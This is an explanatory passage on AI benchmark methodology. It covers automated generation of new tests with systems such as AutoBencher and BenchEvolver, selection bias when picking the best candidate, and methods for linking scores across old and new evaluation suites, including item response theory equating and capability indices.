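The results for Kimi K3.1 Pro are stronger evidence of uneven ability. It leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 but trails GPT-6 Astra by 29 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, far more than noise would explain. Kimi may be good at ordinary command-line work and weak at science. Since the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public, its developer may also have trained it on similar ones. A private set of ordinary command-line tasks would help distinguish these explanations, so it would be a good candidate for the next test.

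### Automated search for new tests

Language models can help find and build candidates. In *AutoBencher* (2024), a person states what a good dataset should achieve, and a model searches for one. The model proposes a description of a dataset, writes questions to fit it, tests existing models on them, and uses the scores to propose better descriptions. The criteria are difficulty, separation between models, and novelty, which depends on the rank correlation between models' accuracy on the new dataset and on existing ones.

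The resulting datasets were 22% more difficult than human-made ones, but the gaps in accuracy between models grew by only 1% on average. A version that skipped the adaptive search but still ranked the finished datasets by the same criteria also beat the human-made datasets on every measure, so much of the benefit came from generating many candidates and keeping the best.

Choosing the best of many candidates exaggerates its merits. Suppose a search produces 20 datasets, all with a true correlation of 0.7 with an existing test, and measures them on 12 models. The dataset that looks most novel will show a correlation of only about 0.24 by chance. The search can also favour questions with wrong answer keys. An evaluator should measure the winner again with new questions and, if possible, different models. *AutoBencher* used human reviewers to check that the answers were correct and the topics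 worthwhile.

Later systems automate parts of the job. *ArenaBencher* (2025) rewrites existing questions so that they still test the same skill, then uses feedback from several models to favour the harder versions. The updated benchmarks were harder and separated models better. *BenchEvolver* (2026) turns saturated programming tasks into harder ones, checks each for consistency and selects those that models often fail. It doesn't need a model stronger than the ones under test. *AutoSciBench* (2026) generates tests for scientific agents in computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. The generated tests were harder than the hand-made originals and received higher average quality scores.

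Building tasks has become cheap. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia, 2026) describes a system that turns a written specification into software engineering tasks in 36 minutes and for $0.79 each, on average. Of its 196 tasks, 189 ran from start to finish with existing tools, though Bouzenia cautions that this doesn't prove the tasks are valid in other ways. At that price, 300 tasks would cost about $240. If human review took as long per task as repairing SWE-Bench Pro did, checking them would take 166 hours.

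AI systems are still weaker at deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked agents to build benchmarks of research tasks that take hours. Without human direction, the agents produced tests that were already nearly saturated. They avoided this only when people gave them specific instructions about what to build and how.

The November suite from Kinniment and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. That wording comes from press accounts such as Newsroom America's, and it doesn't make clear whether any of the designs came close.

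These findings are compatible with the success of *AutoSciBench*, because a test can be difficult and well made without answering a question an expert needs answered. For now, the sensible approach is for people to choose the decision the test will inform and the skill it will measure, for models to generate and build the tasks, and for people to check a sample before relying on the scores.

### Linking old and new tests

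Replacing a test makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. In version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 12 points behind the leader, Opus 5.5. About 7 of those 12 points come from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, where Kimi trails by 25 and 31 points respectively. Someone who plotted both versions on one chart could mistake the change of tests for a sudden decline in open-weight models.

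The simplest way to link scores on the old and new suites is to run several models on both. If the score differences for six models have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average difference is about 1.2 points. The models should cover a range of ability, because a difference measured only on the strongest models may not hold for weaker ones.

Another method is to keep some items in both tests. Item response theory gives each shared item a difficulty on the old scale and another on the new one. To convert an ability from the new scale to the old, the evaluator computes

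old-scale ability = A · (new-scale ability) + B

where A is the standard deviation of the shared items' difficulties on the old scale divided by that on the new, and B is their old average minus A times their new average. Suppose the difficulties have an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on the old scale, and −1.0 and 0.8 on the new. Then A = 1.25 and B = 2.25, so a model with an ability of 1.2 on the new scale has 3.75 on the old.

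Shared items must be neither trivial nor impossible for the models used to estimate their difficulty. They must also stay private. If leaks make the shared items half a logit easier for new models, B will be about 0.6 too high in this example. At a rate of 2 logits a year, that would exaggerate progress by almost four months.

A common scale can connect tests that share no items. Epoch AI fits results from 59 benchmarks together to produce its Epoch Capabilities Index, which currently reports scores for 264 models. It enters the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty, so the index can continue across the correction. New results can still shift the estimates for older models.

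Human working time is another common unit, and it lets METR place tasks from different suites on one scale. But the unit is imprecise. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the confidence intervals for models' time horizons widened by 14%, and that figure doesn't cover errors that affect every task in the same direction.

Evaluators can also use one index to rank models and another to track progress. Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index on the same day as version 5, so the company can replace tests that no longer separate the leading models and still measure long-term change on a continuous scale. An evaluator with only one suite should keep running the old tests until enough models have been tested on both versions to estimate how their scores relate.
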